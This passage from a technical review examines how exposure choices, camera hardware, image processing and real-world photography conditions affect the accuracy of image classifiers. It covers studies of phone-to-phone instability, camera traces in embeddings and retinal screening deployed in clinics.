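The first is the quality of the prints. The released photographs look blurrier than the new ones, which could make the pictures harder to recognise and change which shots get a high confidence. But the new small prints at 28 mm resemble the original photographs in most respects. Poor prints should also have lowered all the scores, yet Lens, the best fixed setting and the best shot all come within five points of their original scores, while auto exposure gains 25.

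The second is metering. If a small picture sits on a large white page, a camera on auto exposure may darken the whole photograph to bring the page down to grey. White paper reflects about 90% of the light and a typical middle grey about 18%, so in the extreme case the picture would come out

log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.18) ≈ 2.3 stops

too dark. The automatic shots in ImageNet-ES Diverse do look dark. But the new small prints also lay on a white page, which nearly filled the height of the frame, and auto exposure coped much better there. A white page can't be the whole explanation unless the two cameras weigh bright areas differently.

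That is part of the third suggestion, the change from a Canon to a Sony camera. Cameras differ in how they meter a scene, how far they raise the ISO and how they process the picture. The fourth suggestion is the change in lighting, from two lamps in the original studio to a single soft light in the new one, but Yuan and colleagues see no clear sign that the original lighting was much harder.

They say that settling the question would take the original uncropped photographs and their exposure data, or new experiments that change one factor at a time. The released files would allow a partial check. For each print and lamp setting, one could compare the brightness of the automatic shots with that of the 27 manual ones, whose exposures are known, and work out how many stops the automatic exposure was from the best one.

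There appears to be no published reply from the developers of Lens.

### Real objects and moving cameras

In a trial with real objects instead of prints, Yuan and colleagues photographed four toys in reflected light, front light and backlight at 288 manual settings, giving 12 cases for each model. On average, the models classified 7.5 cases correctly with auto exposure and 6.2 with Lens, so the gap of 11 percentage points amounts to little more than one case. Eight of the 12 model configurations did better with auto exposure, two did better with Lens, and two did equally well, but all were tested on the same four toys. Lens also had ten times as many photographs to choose from as in the tests with prints, and so more chances to pick one that the model misclassified with high confidence.

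In the larger SNAP collection, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found the highest accuracy close to the auto exposure setting, so this collection also gives little reason to distrust auto exposure in an ordinary scene.

Auto exposure is harder when the camera moves. In a dark room, auto exposure may set a long shutter time, which blurs the picture if the camera is turning. Lens can't help much here, because the scene changes while it takes test shots. *JOCA* (2025) instead uses each frame to predict the exposure time and amplification for the next one.

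Kim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *ADEPT*, tested a related method on a mobile robot that used a network to estimate distances from a single photograph. A second, smaller network rated how useful each frame was for estimating distance, and a controller chose the next setting using recent ratings, the light and the robot's motion. Across nine combinations of scene and light, the error in estimated distance was 14.6% lower than with auto exposure and 10.0% lower than with the best earlier controller they tested. This result also comes from the Seoul group, and estimating distance is a different task from labelling an object. But the method had to choose a setting before taking the picture, as a working camera must.

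### How much of the best-shot score is luck

Yuan and colleagues conclude that choosing the exposure could still improve accuracy a lot, because the best shot scores far above every other method. On the original photographs it scores 74.6%, compared with 49.0% for Lens. Baek and colleagues attribute the gap between Lens and the best shot to the classifiers' overconfidence, which better methods might correct.

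The best-shot score is the result of an *oracle*, a selector that knows the correct answer. It gives a model 27 attempts and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being right, the score would be

1 − 0.8²⁷ ≈ 99.8%

even if no setting were better than any other. The measured 74.6% is much lower, so the attempts are not independent. Some pictures fail at every setting, and others succeed at many.

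Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *ImageNet-Hard*, where they gave classifiers 324 different crops of each picture and counted only the best one. They reported a baseline for guessing next to each score. AlexNet, a network from 2012, rose from 56% with one crop to 90% with the best of 324, while guessing a different label for each crop would score 32%. For 27 photographs and 200 labels, the same baseline is 13.5%, so guessing can't explain a score of 74.6%.

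This baseline misses a more important kind of luck. A classifier may waver between two or three plausible labels, and small differences in noise then decide which one it returns. Suppose that 10 of the 27 settings give a usable exposure and the other 17 always fail. Suppose also that the model

- always recognises 35% of the pictures at a usable setting,
- recognises another 40% with a chance of 40% per shot, whichever usable setting the camera uses,
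- never recognises the remaining 25%.

| | This example | Measured on ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all settings | 19% | 19.8% |
| Best fixed setting | 35% + 0.4 × 40% = 51% | 51.5% |
| Best shot | 35% + (1 − 0.6¹⁰) × 40% ≈ 75% | 74.6% |

In the example, all usable settings suit each picture equally well, so choosing a setting for each picture would gain nothing over a good fixed one. The example still reproduces all three measured figures. The same figures could also arise if each uncertain picture had its own settings that always worked, and a perfect controller would then gain over 20 points. The published averages are not enough to tell which case is true.

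The problem is clearer in the trial with toys. Its models chose from 1,000 labels, and Yuan and colleagues accepted any of 118 dog breeds and similar labels for the dog, 12 labels for the cars and 3 for the frog. With 288 attempts, a program that picked labels at random would almost always succeed at least once for the dog, and would do so 97% of the time for each car and 58% of the time for the frog. Its best-shot score would be about 88%, so the measured 97.9% is very weak evidence for the value of choosing a setting.

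Repeating the photographs would show how much of the gain is attainable and how much is luck. The experimenter would photograph every picture twice at each setting, under the same light, then use the first round and the correct labels to choose the best setting for each picture. Only the second round would be scored. If several settings succeeded in the first round, the score would be their average in the second. In the example above, the score would fall from 75% to 51%, because the lucky shots would not repeat. If particular settings really suited particular pictures, it would stay near 75%. With only two rounds, chance would still cause some wrong choices of setting, so the score would tend to underestimate the true limit. More rounds would bring it closer.

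A useful control is to take 27 photographs at one good setting and count only the best one. Because the setting is the same, any gain over the average photograph is due to chance. Some of that gain may still be useful, because a vote among the photographs can recover the correct label when it is the most common answer and the errors are spread over several other labels. That would be a reason to take more photographs, whatever their settings.

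In a related analysis of distance estimation, Kim and colleagues split the variation in error, measured relative to the best setting in each scene, into several parts. Differences between camera settings that were consistent across all four types of scene accounted for 70%, and differences that depended on the type of scene accounted for 19%. About 10% remained unexplained. A good fixed setting could address the first part, and adapting to the scene would help only with the second. These figures average over many frames and cover only four types of scene, so they don't show how much a classifier could gain from a separate setting for every picture.

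A first check for classifiers could use the existing photographs in ImageNet-ES Diverse. For each print and lighting condition, comparing a model's best result on the five automatic shots with its average result would show how much it gains from extra attempts when nobody changes the settings.

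## The same scene photographed with different cameras

Switching to another camera changes the lens, sensor, exposure choices, ISP and file format at once. To measure the combined effect, researchers photograph the same scenes with several cameras and run the same classifier on every picture.

### Five phones in front of one screen

Cidon and colleagues (2021) compared photographs from five phones: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10 LTE, an HTC Desire 10 Lifestyle and a Motorola Moto G5. They mounted the phones in front of a computer screen in a room with blackout curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app triggered each camera. The phones photographed the pictures from five angles, and the whole project produced 68,125 photographs. A single MobileNetV2 model, trained on ImageNet, labelled them all.

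The network's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on at least one other's.

These figures also limit how often the network could have been right on all five phones or wrong on all five. If average accuracy is 62% and instability is 15%, the network classified 15% of the pictures correctly on one to four phones and incorrectly on the rest. Those pictures contribute between 3 and 12 points of the accuracy, so the network must have been right on all five phones for 50% to 59% of the pictures and wrong on all five for 26% to 35%. Of the pictures it recognised on at least one phone, it misclassified a little over a fifth on another.

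When the network classified a picture correctly from some phones and incorrectly from others, its confidence was usually low and almost the same for right and wrong answers. An app could use low confidence to ask for another photograph, but not to decide which phone's photograph gave the right answer. For a smaller group of these pictures, confidence was very high on one phone and low on another.

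In *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*, Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024) photographed five drinking vessels with six webcams and classified the pictures with ResNet-18. Here too, the top label sometimes depended on the webcam, particularly when the background was complex or the network gave similar probabilities to related labels such as cups and mugs.

Framing explains some of this. The webcams' angles of view ranged from 55° to 90°, so at the same distance an object looks

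tan(45°) ÷ tan(27.5°) ≈ 1.9

times as wide with the narrowest as with the widest. Labels also differed between webcams with similar angles, however. Five vessels are enough to show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Looking for the cause

Cidon and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the pipeline made the network's results differ between phones. The Samsung and the iPhone could save raw files, so three of the tests used those files and varied one step in converting them to images. To test processors and operating systems, the researchers loaded identical files onto five other phones and ran the network on them.

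| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85 and 50 | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Raw-conversion software | Photoshop and ImageMagick | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | five phones | – | 0.6% |

The format test also varied the strength of compression, because each format used its default settings. The WebP files averaged 0.29 MB, while the PNG files, which preserve every pixel value, averaged 6.49 MB. The versions look almost identical, but the network labelled one purse correctly in JPEG, as a "safety pin" in HEIF (the iPhone's format) and as a "stethoscope" in PNG.

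In the conversion test, the network was less accurate overall on Photoshop's pictures. The two accuracies and the instability imply that it was right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.5% of the photographs and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.7%. The 14.1% instability shows how much processing can matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of any phone's ISP, because the ISPs of two phones may differ more or less than these desktop programs do.

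In the test of processors, the Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave the same predictions as each other but differed slightly from the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones also decoded the JPEG files into different pixel values from the other three. With PNG files, all five phones agreed, so JPEG decoding caused the 0.6% disagreement and the processors had no measurable effect.

The four percentages add up to 32%, about twice the instability between the phones themselves, so they aren't shares of a total. The same picture may count in every test, because a picture near the border between two labels may switch whenever anything changes. The tests also compared different numbers of versions, and the last one used different pictures.

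Another experiment by Cidon and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that differences in processing and compression explain most of the instability. They had the Samsung and the iPhone save raw files and converted them to PNG with ImageMagick, so that both phones' pictures went through the same software. Instability fell by only 11.5% on average, which would take it from 15% to about 13%.

The phones may have partly processed the "raw" files, and the lenses, sensors, framing and random noise still differed. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that using a shared converter helps only a little for this pair of phones.

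### Stability training

A more successful remedy was to train the network to respond in the same way to two versions of a picture. Cidon and colleagues adapted this method, *stability training*, from earlier work on image noise. For a picture x and a second version x′, the network minimises

L = L₀(x) + α × Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, Lₛ is a penalty for responding differently to the two versions, and α sets the balance between them. Cidon and colleagues tried two forms of Lₛ. With f(x) for the embedding and P(y | x) for the probability of label y, they are

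- **embedding distance:** ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖
- **relative entropy:** Σ P(y | x) × log(P(y | x) ÷ P(y | x′)), summed over all labels

Neither form directly penalises a change of label. Suppose the probabilities of "water bottle" and "bubble" go from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%. The label changes, and the penalty, measured as relative entropy with natural logarithms, is 0.08. If they go from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the label stays the same, but the penalty is higher, at 0.12. The method reduces label changes indirectly, by making all responses steadier.

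Cidon and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on Samsung photographs, using several sources for the second version of each photograph. The table shows the instability between Samsung and iPhone photographs after training.

| Second version of the picture | Embedding distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone photograph of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of ten iPhone photographs of the same kind of object | 4.22% | 5.72% |
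| Random changes in colour, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Random pixel noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |

According to the abstract, these techniques reduce instability by 75%. If 3.91% is what remains after that reduction, instability started at about 15.6%. That is within the 14% to 17% measured across five phones, but the table compares only two, and instability between two phones can't be higher than instability across a group of five that includes them. Cidon and colleagues show the two-phone figure before training only in a chart, without a number.

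Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs reduces instability from 15.6% to 7.2%. Adding stability training reduces it to 3.9%, which is 46% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning alone. Some of the first reduction probably comes from higher accuracy, because the network had been trained on photographs of the same five kinds of object, and an accurate model has less room for instability.

The test was also small. Every figure in the table is within rounding of a whole number of pictures out of 332. If the test set was that size, 3.91% is 13 unstable pictures and 7.22% is 24. The margin of error on this difference of 11 pictures is about 12 either way if the two networks failed on different pictures, and smaller if their failures overlapped. A full set of iPhone photographs did better than ten per category by a single picture.

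The row with random changes in colour, brightness, contrast and compression may be the most useful for a developer. With relative entropy, this method reached 4.52% without any iPhone photographs in training, so it was tested on a phone the network hadn't seen. The two better results came from networks trained on pictures from both test phones, so they don't show how well those networks would perform on a third.

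Cidon and colleagues also tried accepting any of the network's three highest-scoring labels, which raised accuracy and reduced instability by about 30% each. This suits a search tool that offers several suggestions but not a program that has to act on one answer.

### Camera traces in embeddings

All these tests of labels used small networks. Ramos and colleagues examined 47 networks with up to 1.1 billion parameters and looked at their embeddings instead. They compared three kinds of training:

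- **Caption-trained** (24 networks): CLIP-style training on pictures and their captions.
- **Supervised** (11 networks): training on ImageNet labels.
- **Self-supervised** (12 networks): training on pictures alone, with methods such as DINOv2 that match altered versions of the same picture.

Simple classifiers could predict JPEG settings and camera properties from these embeddings. To test the camera properties, Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs from 2000 to 2024 whose files still recorded the camera and its settings. They included at most ten pictures per photographer each month. No photographer's pictures were in both the training and test sets, so the classifier couldn't rely on recognising someone's style.

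With the central 95% of each picture hidden, the classifier identified the camera's manufacturer from nine options more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained network, and more than 30% with some. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy stayed below 20% with some supervised networks and did not exceed 30% with any self-supervised network. It was higher when the whole picture was visible, probably because people use different cameras for different subjects.

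Camera traces that a classifier can detect might still do no harm. To test whether cameras interfere with matching, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs, called PairCams. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, photographed once with a phone and once with an older digital camera. Both cameras set exposure and white balance automatically, and neither used a flash.

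The network was given a query photograph and had to find the matching photograph, which showed the same scene taken with a different type of camera, in a collection. In one version of the test, all the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the match, so camera type couldn't help the network find it. In the other version, the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query, so a network that partly matches cameras instead of content would tend to pick one of them.

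Every network did worse in the second version, and the caption-trained ones declined the most. One network went from finding almost every partner to finding fewer than 85%. This arrangement is close to a worst case, because only the correct picture comes from a different camera type than the query. The cameras also differed widely in age, with almost all the phones dating from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier. Switching between two current phones might therefore reduce accuracy less.

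JPEG compression had a similar effect on labels. Ramos and colleagues labelled each ImageNet test picture by a vote among the ten most similar training pictures. In one case, only the training pictures of the correct category had the same JPEG setting as the test picture. In the reverse case, only the training pictures of the other categories did. Accuracy differed considerably between the two cases, especially for caption-trained networks. When the settings were spread at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all pictures had the same setting.

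This suggests that mixing cameras in a dataset is fairly harmless as long as the mix is the same for every label. It causes problems when camera and label are correlated, for instance if a factory photographs its good parts with one phone and its faulty parts with another.

### Augmentation as an explanation

Self-supervised networks are trained on heavily altered pictures. DINOv2's training, for example, randomly changes the colours, turns some pictures grey and blurs others. Such *augmentation* removes many of the fine differences between cameras, while training on captions, as in CLIP, normally leaves them in place. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this is why caption-trained networks are the most sensitive.

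Training a CLIP-style network on about 15 million captioned pictures with DINOv2's colour changes, greying and blurring made JPEG settings and other processing much harder to read from the embeddings than training without them. Processing also interfered much less with labels. Both results held whether training started from scratch or from an existing network. Camera properties also became harder to read, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

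Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. SigLIP is trained without heavy augmentation, yet its embeddings reveal less about JPEG compression than those of other caption-trained networks. The three groups also differ in training pictures and network design. Some supervised networks, mainly ConvNeXts, were almost as sensitive as the caption-trained ones.

*Invisible Shortcuts*, a 2026 study by largely the same team, tested the team's suggestion that networks learn these traces as clues to the label. It assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of training pictures that used their category's setting. The rest used a random setting. When all the settings were random, the embeddings of a ResNet-50 revealed almost nothing about compression. As more pictures used their category's setting, the embeddings revealed more about compression, and also more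 about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the experiment hadn't linked to anything.

In captioned photographs, subjects are naturally linked to camera settings. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. The study drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures from a public collection, with strong, ordinary and weak links between subject and camera settings, and trained a CLIP-style ResNet-50 on each. The camera interfered most with matching in the model trained on the set with strong links. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the camera from the embeddings followed a less clear pattern.

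A further experiment compared different kinds of augmentation. Blur alone made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to processing but barely affected its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since strong augmentation makes camera and processing clues harder to use.

Developers who can't retrain a network can correct its embeddings instead. *Invisible Shortcuts* added one layer to do this, and trained it against a classifier that predicted each image's JPEG settings from the embeddings. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other processing and to cameras, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures stayed the same or rose slightly. On altered pictures and drawings, the correction helped the most sensitive networks but sometimes hurt DINOv2, which had less to correct.

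### Training on one phone and testing on another

The networks in the phone and webcam comparisons had been trained on pictures from many cameras. A classifier trained only on pictures from one phone may overfit to that phone's camera.

*HeteroSwitch* (Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on one phone's photographs and tested on another's. It used nine phones, with a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive model each from Samsung, LG and Google. The phones stood on a tripod in a dark room and photographed ImageNet pictures from 12 categories on a monitor. The table shows some of the losses, compared with testing on the phone used for training.

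| Trained on | Pixel 2 | Pixel 5 | LG G7 | Galaxy S9 | Galaxy S22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | – | 1.0% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.0% |
| Pixel 5 | 5.7% | – | 20.0% | 12.9% | 22.4% |
| LG G7 | 21.3% | 32.7% | – | 11.6% | 42.7% |
| Galaxy S9 | 25.5% | 29.6% | 11.1% | – | 50.7% |
| Galaxy S22 | 21.4% | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.9% | – |

Accuracy fell by an average of 19.4% over all 72 pairs of training and test cameras. The losses are probably shares of the original accuracy rather than percentage points, since Kim and colleagues calculate their other changes that way. The loss was smallest between the two Pixels, but the largest loss was also between phones from one manufacturer, with training on the Galaxy S9 and testing on the Galaxy S22. The loss was less than half as large with training on the S22 and testing on the S9.

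In Cidon and colleagues' study, MobileNetV2's accuracy differed by at most five points between phones. The two studies used different sets of phones, but the difference in training probably explains much of the gap between their results. MobileNetV2 was trained on ImageNet's varied photographs, while each of these classifiers was trained on photographs of 12 kinds of object from a single phone.

When Kim and colleagues trained on raw sensor data, the average loss on a new phone was 32% to 56%, depending on the phone, compared with 13% to 34% for finished photographs. The ISPs therefore removed more differences between sensors than they added. A shared converter may have achieved so little for the Samsung and the iPhone partly because a general program doesn't correct each sensor's peculiarities as well as the manufacturer's own ISP.

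### The processing steps that matter most

Kim and colleagues compared the steps of an ISP by processing raw files in software and leaving out or replacing one step at a time. Accuracy fell by 56% without white balance and by 49% without tone mapping. No phone leaves these steps out, so the figures exaggerate the differences between real phones. But replacing either step with another method also significantly reduced accuracy. The other steps had less effect.

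Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, found much smaller drops in accuracy when they kept white balance and tone fixed. They combined three methods of demosaicing, two of sharpening and two of noise reduction into 12 simulated ISPs, and ran the same raw microscope images of white blood cells through each. A ResNet-18 trained with one ISP and tested on all 12 was 80% accurate on average, compared with 82% on the ISP it had trained with. Accuracy fell far more with one of the ISPs than with the others.

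The effect also depends on the task. In a second test, a network outlined cars in drone photographs. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.71 to 0.65 when the image signal processor (ISP) changed. Sharpening and noise reduction both alter fine edges, which matter more for an outline than for a label.

Since white balance and tone matter so much, Kim and colleagues varied both at random during training:

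- **White balance:** multiply the red, green and blue values by three random factors, each between 1 − d and 1 + d.
- **Tone:** raise every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a random power between 1 − d and 1 + d.

They tested this in *federated learning*, in which many phones train a shared model without uploading their photographs. The random changes raised average accuracy across the nine phones from 64.0% to 66.8%. When each phone in turn was left out of training, the lowest accuracy on a left-out phone rose from 61.2% to 63.8%. The full method, which uses the changes selectively and averages successive versions of the model, reached 67.4% and 64.7% on these two measures. On a collection of users' photographs from more than a thousand types of device, the full method raised average precision only from 47.7% to 47.8%.

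A learned ISP is another option. *UniISP* (2026) trained one on raw photographs from a Sony camera and used it on low-light street scenes from a Nikon, where a detector had to find people, bicycles and cars. The detector scored 32.1 out of 100, 2.1 points below one trained on the Nikon's own raw files. This result covers one pair of cameras and a different task from labelling, but the loss is small for a sensor the system was not trained on.

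### Separating the camera from the objects

Specialised classifiers can lose a lot of accuracy on a new camera. *ColFigPhotoAttnNet* (2025) tested networks that distinguish photographs of real fingers from photographs of fakes. The networks tended to do best on the phone used for training, and all of them performed poorly when moved between a Google Pixel 3 and an iPhone 13 Pro. After training on the Pixel, the paper's own network rejected 26% of real fingers on the iPhone when set to accept 10% of the fakes.

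*AdvBlur* (2025) reports classification accuracy for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. A network trained on photographs from one type of retinal camera was 67% accurate on one unfamiliar type and 82% on another. The AdvBlur network, trained on photographs from three types of camera and on artificially blurred pictures, averaged 83% on the same two unfamiliar types. Clinics with different cameras also see different patients, so camera type alone may not account for the 15-point gap between 67% and 82%.

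*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reports the accuracy of three pretrained networks on 13 kinds of waste photographed with two phones. For 11 of them, the networks' accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between the phones. For mango peel and potato peel, the difference was 9.7 to 27.6 points. The paper attributes this larger gap to the pieces of peel rather than the phones, because the most difficult pieces in the collection had all been photographed with the same phone, a Galaxy M31.

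Photographing the same objects with both cameras avoids this mistake. Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, photographed samples of cloudy water in a closed box with its own lamp. They trained a network to estimate cloudiness on a continuous scale from Samsung Galaxy A52 photographs of 162 samples, then tested it on Huawei P60 Pro photographs of 103 of the same samples.

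In fairly clear water, below 10 units on a scale that ran to about 50, the network was about as accurate on the Huawei as on the Samsung. In cloudier water, it increasingly underestimated the cloudiness on the Huawei. The Samsung used fixed exposure and white balance, while the Huawei set its own exposure and switched between ISO 50 and 100. The Huawei's automatic adjustments may have hidden some of the change in brightness that the network relied on, but the cameras' lenses, sensors and image signal processors also differed.

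## Photographs from ordinary use and deployed systems

In the comparisons between cameras, a researcher chose the subjects and set up the equipment. Outside the laboratory, the photographs come from hurried nurses, people who can't see their phone's screen, and unattended cameras in forests. A classifier's accuracy on these photographs depends partly on the photographs used to train it.

### What training photographs look like

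Kotseruba and Tsotsos, whose survey found that 72% of photographs were taken on auto exposure, covered 13 collections that together list 1.3 billion images. They obtained about 980 million of these, because many collections distribute only web links and some links no longer work. Of the images obtained, 44.7 million (4.6%, or 3.3% of those listed) still carried the shutter time, f-number and ISO.

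| Collection | Images listed | Share obtained | Share of listed images with all three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.6 million | 100% | 3.8% |
| YFCC15M, from Flickr | 15.4 million | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| WIT, from Wikipedia | 26.5 million | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| LAION-400M, from the web | 413.6 million | 73.6% | 1.4% |
| COYO, from the web | 747.0 million | 68.7% | 2.1% |
| All 13 | 1.3 billion | 73.3% | 3.3% |

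The Flickr and Wikipedia collections in the table make up 3% of the listed images but supply 48% of those with camera settings. The survey therefore describes pictures uploaded to these two sites much better than the general web pictures that CLIP-style networks are often trained on.

The known settings cluster in a few ranges, such as f/2.8 to f/8, ISO 100 to 400 and 1/30 to 1/125 s, which suggests well-lit rooms and daylight. Kotseruba and Tsotsos infer from the use of automatic exposure that most of the photographs are well exposed. They did not measure the pictures' brightness, and their "auto" group includes modes in which the photographer sets the aperture or shutter time and the camera sets the rest.

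About 3% of the 980 million images are known to have been taken with auto exposure and about 1% with manual exposure. The other 95% may or may not be similar. Even files that retain the three settings seldom record the lighting or white balance. Nobody therefore knows how many dim or tinted photographs a large model was trained on, which makes it hard to test whether training on such photographs is what makes some models robust.

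### Photographs by blind people

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 phone photographs that blind people had sent to remote helpers to find out what was in front of them. Crowdworkers marked which of 200 ImageNet categories each picture contained, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the marked categories.

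Earlier work had also labeled 7,147 of the pictures for flaws such as blur. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers, all from 2023 or earlier. The most accurate was VOLO, which scores 87.0% on ImageNet.

| Pictures | Number | Average gap to clean pictures, 100 models | Accuracy of VOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,949 | – | 59.7% |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points | 55.4% |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 points | 56.9% |
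| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 points | 54.7% |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points | 53.1% |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 points | 49.6% |
| Partly covered | 169 | 17.5 points | 40.8% |
| Any flaw | 5,193 | 10.3 points | 51.8% |

The rows for dark, bright and covered pictures are based on few photographs. With 287 pictures, the margin of error on one model's accuracy is about six points, which is more than the accuracy VOLO loses on dark pictures.

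Flaws explain the smaller part of the drop from ImageNet. Compared with ImageNet, the models lost an average of 31.6 points on the clean pictures and 41.9 on the flawed ones, so about three quarters of the loss on flawed pictures also occurs when people see nothing wrong. The pictures show different objects and more cluttered scenes than ImageNet, and ten common categories appear in more than half of them. "Clean" means only that crowdworkers noticed no flaw, so the 31.6 points could include effects of a phone's noise reduction or colours that people don't notice.

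The effect of flaws is uncertain because a picture could count as both flawed and clean. Each label required only two of five crowdworkers. The published totals imply that 1,995 pictures belong to both groups, which probably makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

The rows are also hard to reconcile. VOLO did better on blurred pictures and on badly framed ones, the two largest groups, than on flawed pictures as a whole. Together, the figures are possible only if VOLO recognised pictures with several flaws more often than pictures with one. Perhaps it did, because people make more mistakes when they photograph large, easily recognised objects at close range, or perhaps the published groups don't match exactly. In either case, the gap for each flaw doesn't measure the effect of that flaw alone.

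### Neighbouring frames of a video

Comparing nearby frames of a video removes most of these differences, because the frames show the same object through the same camera. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on each side of it.

Four reviewers compared each neighbouring frame with the central one. They discarded the neighbouring frame if the object, background or blur had changed noticeably, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one of the two. They kept about 81% of the pairs. Shankar and colleagues then compared each classifier's accuracy on the central frames with its worst-case accuracy, which counts a video as correct only if the classifier labels every remaining frame correctly.

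| Network | ImageNet-Vid videos, central → worst frame | YouTube-BB videos, central → worst frame |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8% → 65.7% | 91.4% → 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8% → 70.2% | 92.9% → 84.7% |

Across more than 45 classifiers, the median drop in accuracy was 16 points on the first set of videos and 10 on the second. Training ResNet-50 on video frames made it far more accurate, but its drop on ImageNet-Vid stayed the same.

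Accuracy on the worst of about 20 frames is a poor guide to how often a user would see an error. If each affected video had a single bad frame, ResNet-152's drop of 14.6 points would shrink to less than one point for a frame picked at random. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a loss of about 3%, using a less strict measure and no human review.

Visible changes between frames explain only a little of the drop. Without the reviewers' selection, ResNet-152 would have lost 16.2 and 10.0 points instead of 14.6 and 8.2. Video compression may also contribute. Networks trained on noisy, blurred or JPEG-compressed pictures lost about as much as the others, which is evidence against this, although such training may not protect against errors specific to video compression. The remaining explanation is a mixture of slight movement, sensor noise and small camera adjustments, whose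 effects cannot be separated using these videos.

These networks are all from 2019 or earlier, but Tan's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that the problem persists. The model's ratings changed when it was given a new photograph of an unchanged street.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A deployed system can also reject a photograph instead of classifying it. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected photographs below a set quality standard, which the clinics often could not meet.

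*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Beede (2020) adds in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that lighting varied between clinics and some images had blurs or dark areas.

A bright room can also affect these photographs by shrinking the patient's pupils, so that less of the camera's light reaches the retina. But haste, nurses' inexperience and eye disease can spoil a photograph too, and neither account gives separate rejection rates for bright and dark rooms. The observers saw poor light and rejected images in the same clinics and reasonably inferred a connection, but they did not measure its size.

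The rejection rate also depends on where the developer sets the standard for accepting an image. At first, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere. The researchers later had eye specialists review these images together with the patient's records, which reduced unnecessary trips without changing the lighting or the classifier.

*AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that a later Thai study found the system as good as retina specialists, although the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images. That study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, took place at nine clinics and excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed.

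Such exclusions can hide the effect of a camera change. If a system rejects 21% of images and is right on 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 0.79 × 90% ≈ 71% of all images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which about 31 eye-screening studies left ungradable images out of their results.

According to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), an Indian system, by contrast, accepted the images of 682 out of 686 eyes, while human graders considered 50 eyes ungradable. Twenty-one of those 50 eyes had cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina with any camera. The system found retinopathy in 124 cases and the human graders found it in 189, so its low rejection rate did not mean that it could read the images.

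*Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that an eye-screening system, unlike some others, performed uniformly across several retinal cameras. These cameras supply their own light and always photograph the same part of the body, so their images can vary less than phone photographs. The retrospective study used existing photographs, so it did not test how nurses would manage with a new device.

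### A new phone for cervical screening

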